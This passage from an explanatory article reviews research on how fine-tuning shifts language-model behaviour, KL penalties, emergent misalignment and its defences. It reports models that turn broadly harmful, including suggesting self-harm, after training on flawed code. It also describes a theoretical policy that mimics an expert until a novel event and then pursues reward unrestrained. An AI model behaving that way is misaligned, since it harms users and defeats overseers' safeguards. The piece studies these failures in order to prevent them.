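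Adding this stage before a final round of reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on mathematical and visual questions by 4.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 6.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. These scores measure ability, so they do not show whether the method also reproduces the expert's restraint.

### How fine-tuning changes other behaviour

A company that fine-tunes a model for one task usually wants the model's other behaviour to stay the same. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much that behaviour changes. They trained four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming and compared each with its original version on 15 measures, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias, flattery of the user and stated desire for power.

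SFT on reference solutions moved these measures by 4.96 percentage points on average, compared with 1.53 points for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. SFT clearly shifted 18 of the 60 combinations of model and measure, and reinforcement learning clearly shifted 3. The largest drop after SFT was 26 points, and the largest rise was 18 points.

The average includes both gains and losses. Under SFT, 28 of the 60 results improved and 30 got worse, so drift is not always harmful. But the losses can be serious. During mathematics training, one model's score for following formatting instructions had fallen by 7.4 points at the first check and by 11.8 at the end.

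They also added a KL penalty to SFT, using the original model as the reference. The table covers two of the models and 112 finer measurements.

| Strength of the KL penalty | Average drift (points) | Clearly shifted measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

The penalty undoes improvements as well as damage. A model that learns nothing also has low drift, so choosing a penalty strength requires task scores alongside these figures.

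The comparison with reinforcement learning does not isolate a single cause either. The reinforcement learning runs used a learning rate a quarter to a half of that used for supervised fine-tuning, and included their own weak KL penalty. They also trained on the model's own answers, which may be the most important difference. Each combination of model, method and task had only one training run.

Developers can also restore lost behaviour after fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained a model on internal company documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43% but cut its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the training data was ordinary chat, the model scored 79% on instruction following but only 36% on the document questions. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, then raised these scores to 83% and 41% respectively.

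### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave far more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including suggestions of self-harm.

Emergent misalignment is a failure outside the training data, but the model's own errors do not cause it. The examples of flawed code don't determine how the model should answer a question unrelated to code, such as one about a dull afternoon. They are consistent with a model that writes bad code but is otherwise helpful, and also with one that is malicious in general. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Soligo and colleagues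 which found that becoming malicious in general takes a smaller change to the weights than learning only to write bad code. If so, a regulariser that favours small changes could select the malicious model.

Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, with 5,400 examples in each case, then asked it 24 general questions and used another model to judge the answers. To check whether the defences impaired learning, they measured whether the model still learned the narrow behaviour in its training data and whether it could learn two harmless tasks: doing arithmetic in which signs such as plus and minus had swapped meanings, and answering questions in Faroese.

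In the table, the first two columns are averages over the four harmful datasets and the last two are shares of correct answers.

| Defence | Harmful general answers | Narrow behaviour learned | Swapped signs | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty (strength 0.1) | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% | 44.6% |
| 5% ordinary safe data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 28.5% | 40.9% |
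| 5% safe data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 43.0% |

The selected data consist of answers to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the original model does. Those misaligned models were trained on the other datasets, so selecting the data did not require knowledge of the attack. A persona vector pushes the model's internal activations towards malice during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. An inoculation prompt works similarly by telling the model during training that it is malicious.

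The KL penalty prevented most of the broad harm, but it also stopped the model from learning that the signs had changed. The penalty did no damage on the Faroese questions. It applies equally to every departure from the original model, so it hinders learning most when the new task contradicts what the model already knows. But its formula alone doesn't explain a score of zero, because at a strength of 0.1 the best policy would still give most of the probability to a clearly demonstrated new token. Slow training or the scaling of the penalty may have contributed.

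Safe data constrains the model on prompts outside the new task, so it doesn't interfere with that task. It therefore adds coverage, whereas the KL penalty in this test applied only to the training texts. With random safe data, 26% of the general answers were incoherent after training on the security answers, compared with 19% without a defence. Only coherent answers could count as harmful, so some of the apparent reduction in harm there may be due to incoherence. The selected data reduced incoherence on all four datasets.

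In a small test with reinforcement learning on school mathematics, mixed-in data again did not reduce accuracy, which was 91.3% with it and 90.7% without it. The KL penalty lowered accuracy slightly, to 87.7%, while a persona vector of the usual strength lowered it to 38.3%, below the 66.3% the model scored before training. Apart from this test, most scores come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

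A model's reports about itself may be better data to mix in than ordinary chat. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, a dataset that also causes emergent misalignment. Mixing in the self-reports worked better than mixing in harmless instructions or using an inoculation prompt. At the highest dose, the self-reports increased the number of training examples by 50%.

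### Why a small KL distance may not be enough

Reinforcement learning for language models usually starts from an imitative model and adds a KL penalty to keep the new policy close to it. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this approach may fail in new situations, even if the penalty works as intended.

They consider an ideal imitator that is unsure which policy the expert follows. It averages over many candidate policies,

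$$\bar\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x),$$

where the weight $w_i$ is higher for candidates that are simple and fit the recordings. The average gives every text at least $w_i$ times the probability that candidate $i$ gives it. It follows that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\Vert\, \bar\pi) \le \log \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

A candidate could behave like the expert until some event that has never occurred before, then do whatever earns the most reward. The recordings contain no such event, so they provide no evidence against this candidate. Its weight is lower only because it takes longer to describe. If the extra description takes 20 bits and the ordinary candidate has nearly all the weight, the KL distance is at most about $\log 2^{20} \approx 13.9$. This bound covers everything the policy does afterwards, so over 10,000 tokens it averages 0.0014 per token.

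After such an event, a policy can therefore pursue its reward almost without restraint while its KL distance stays small. This is harmful if the reward differs from what people want. It is reasonable for the imitator to be uncertain about what the expert would do, but the penalty then does little to stop the policy from taking any action the expert might take.

The argument assumes that the imitator resembles this ideal average, that the situation is new in a way that is simple to describe, and that reinforcement learning is strong enough to find the harmful policy. Real networks only approximate such an average. The theorem shows that a harmful policy can satisfy the KL limit, but does not show that training will find it. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues fine-tuned a language model and observed behaviour they consider consistent with the theory, but they accept that the systems of the time were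 too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

The tests of KL penalties described above do not settle the argument, which concerns situations where the original model has no established way of answering. Elcock and colleagues found little drift after reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but their rewards were based on checking mathematics and code, and their benchmarks used familiar kinds of questions. Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty on narrow training data also protected behaviour on unrelated prompts. This is encouraging, but those prompts were ordinary questions that the original model already had an established way of answering.

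Cohen, Hutter and colleagues propose a more cautious alternative. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the expert assigns it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks the expert for help. It acts normally in familiar situations, where the models agree, and hands over control in new ones, where they disagree. This is much like SeqRejectron, and it also requires somebody who can answer.
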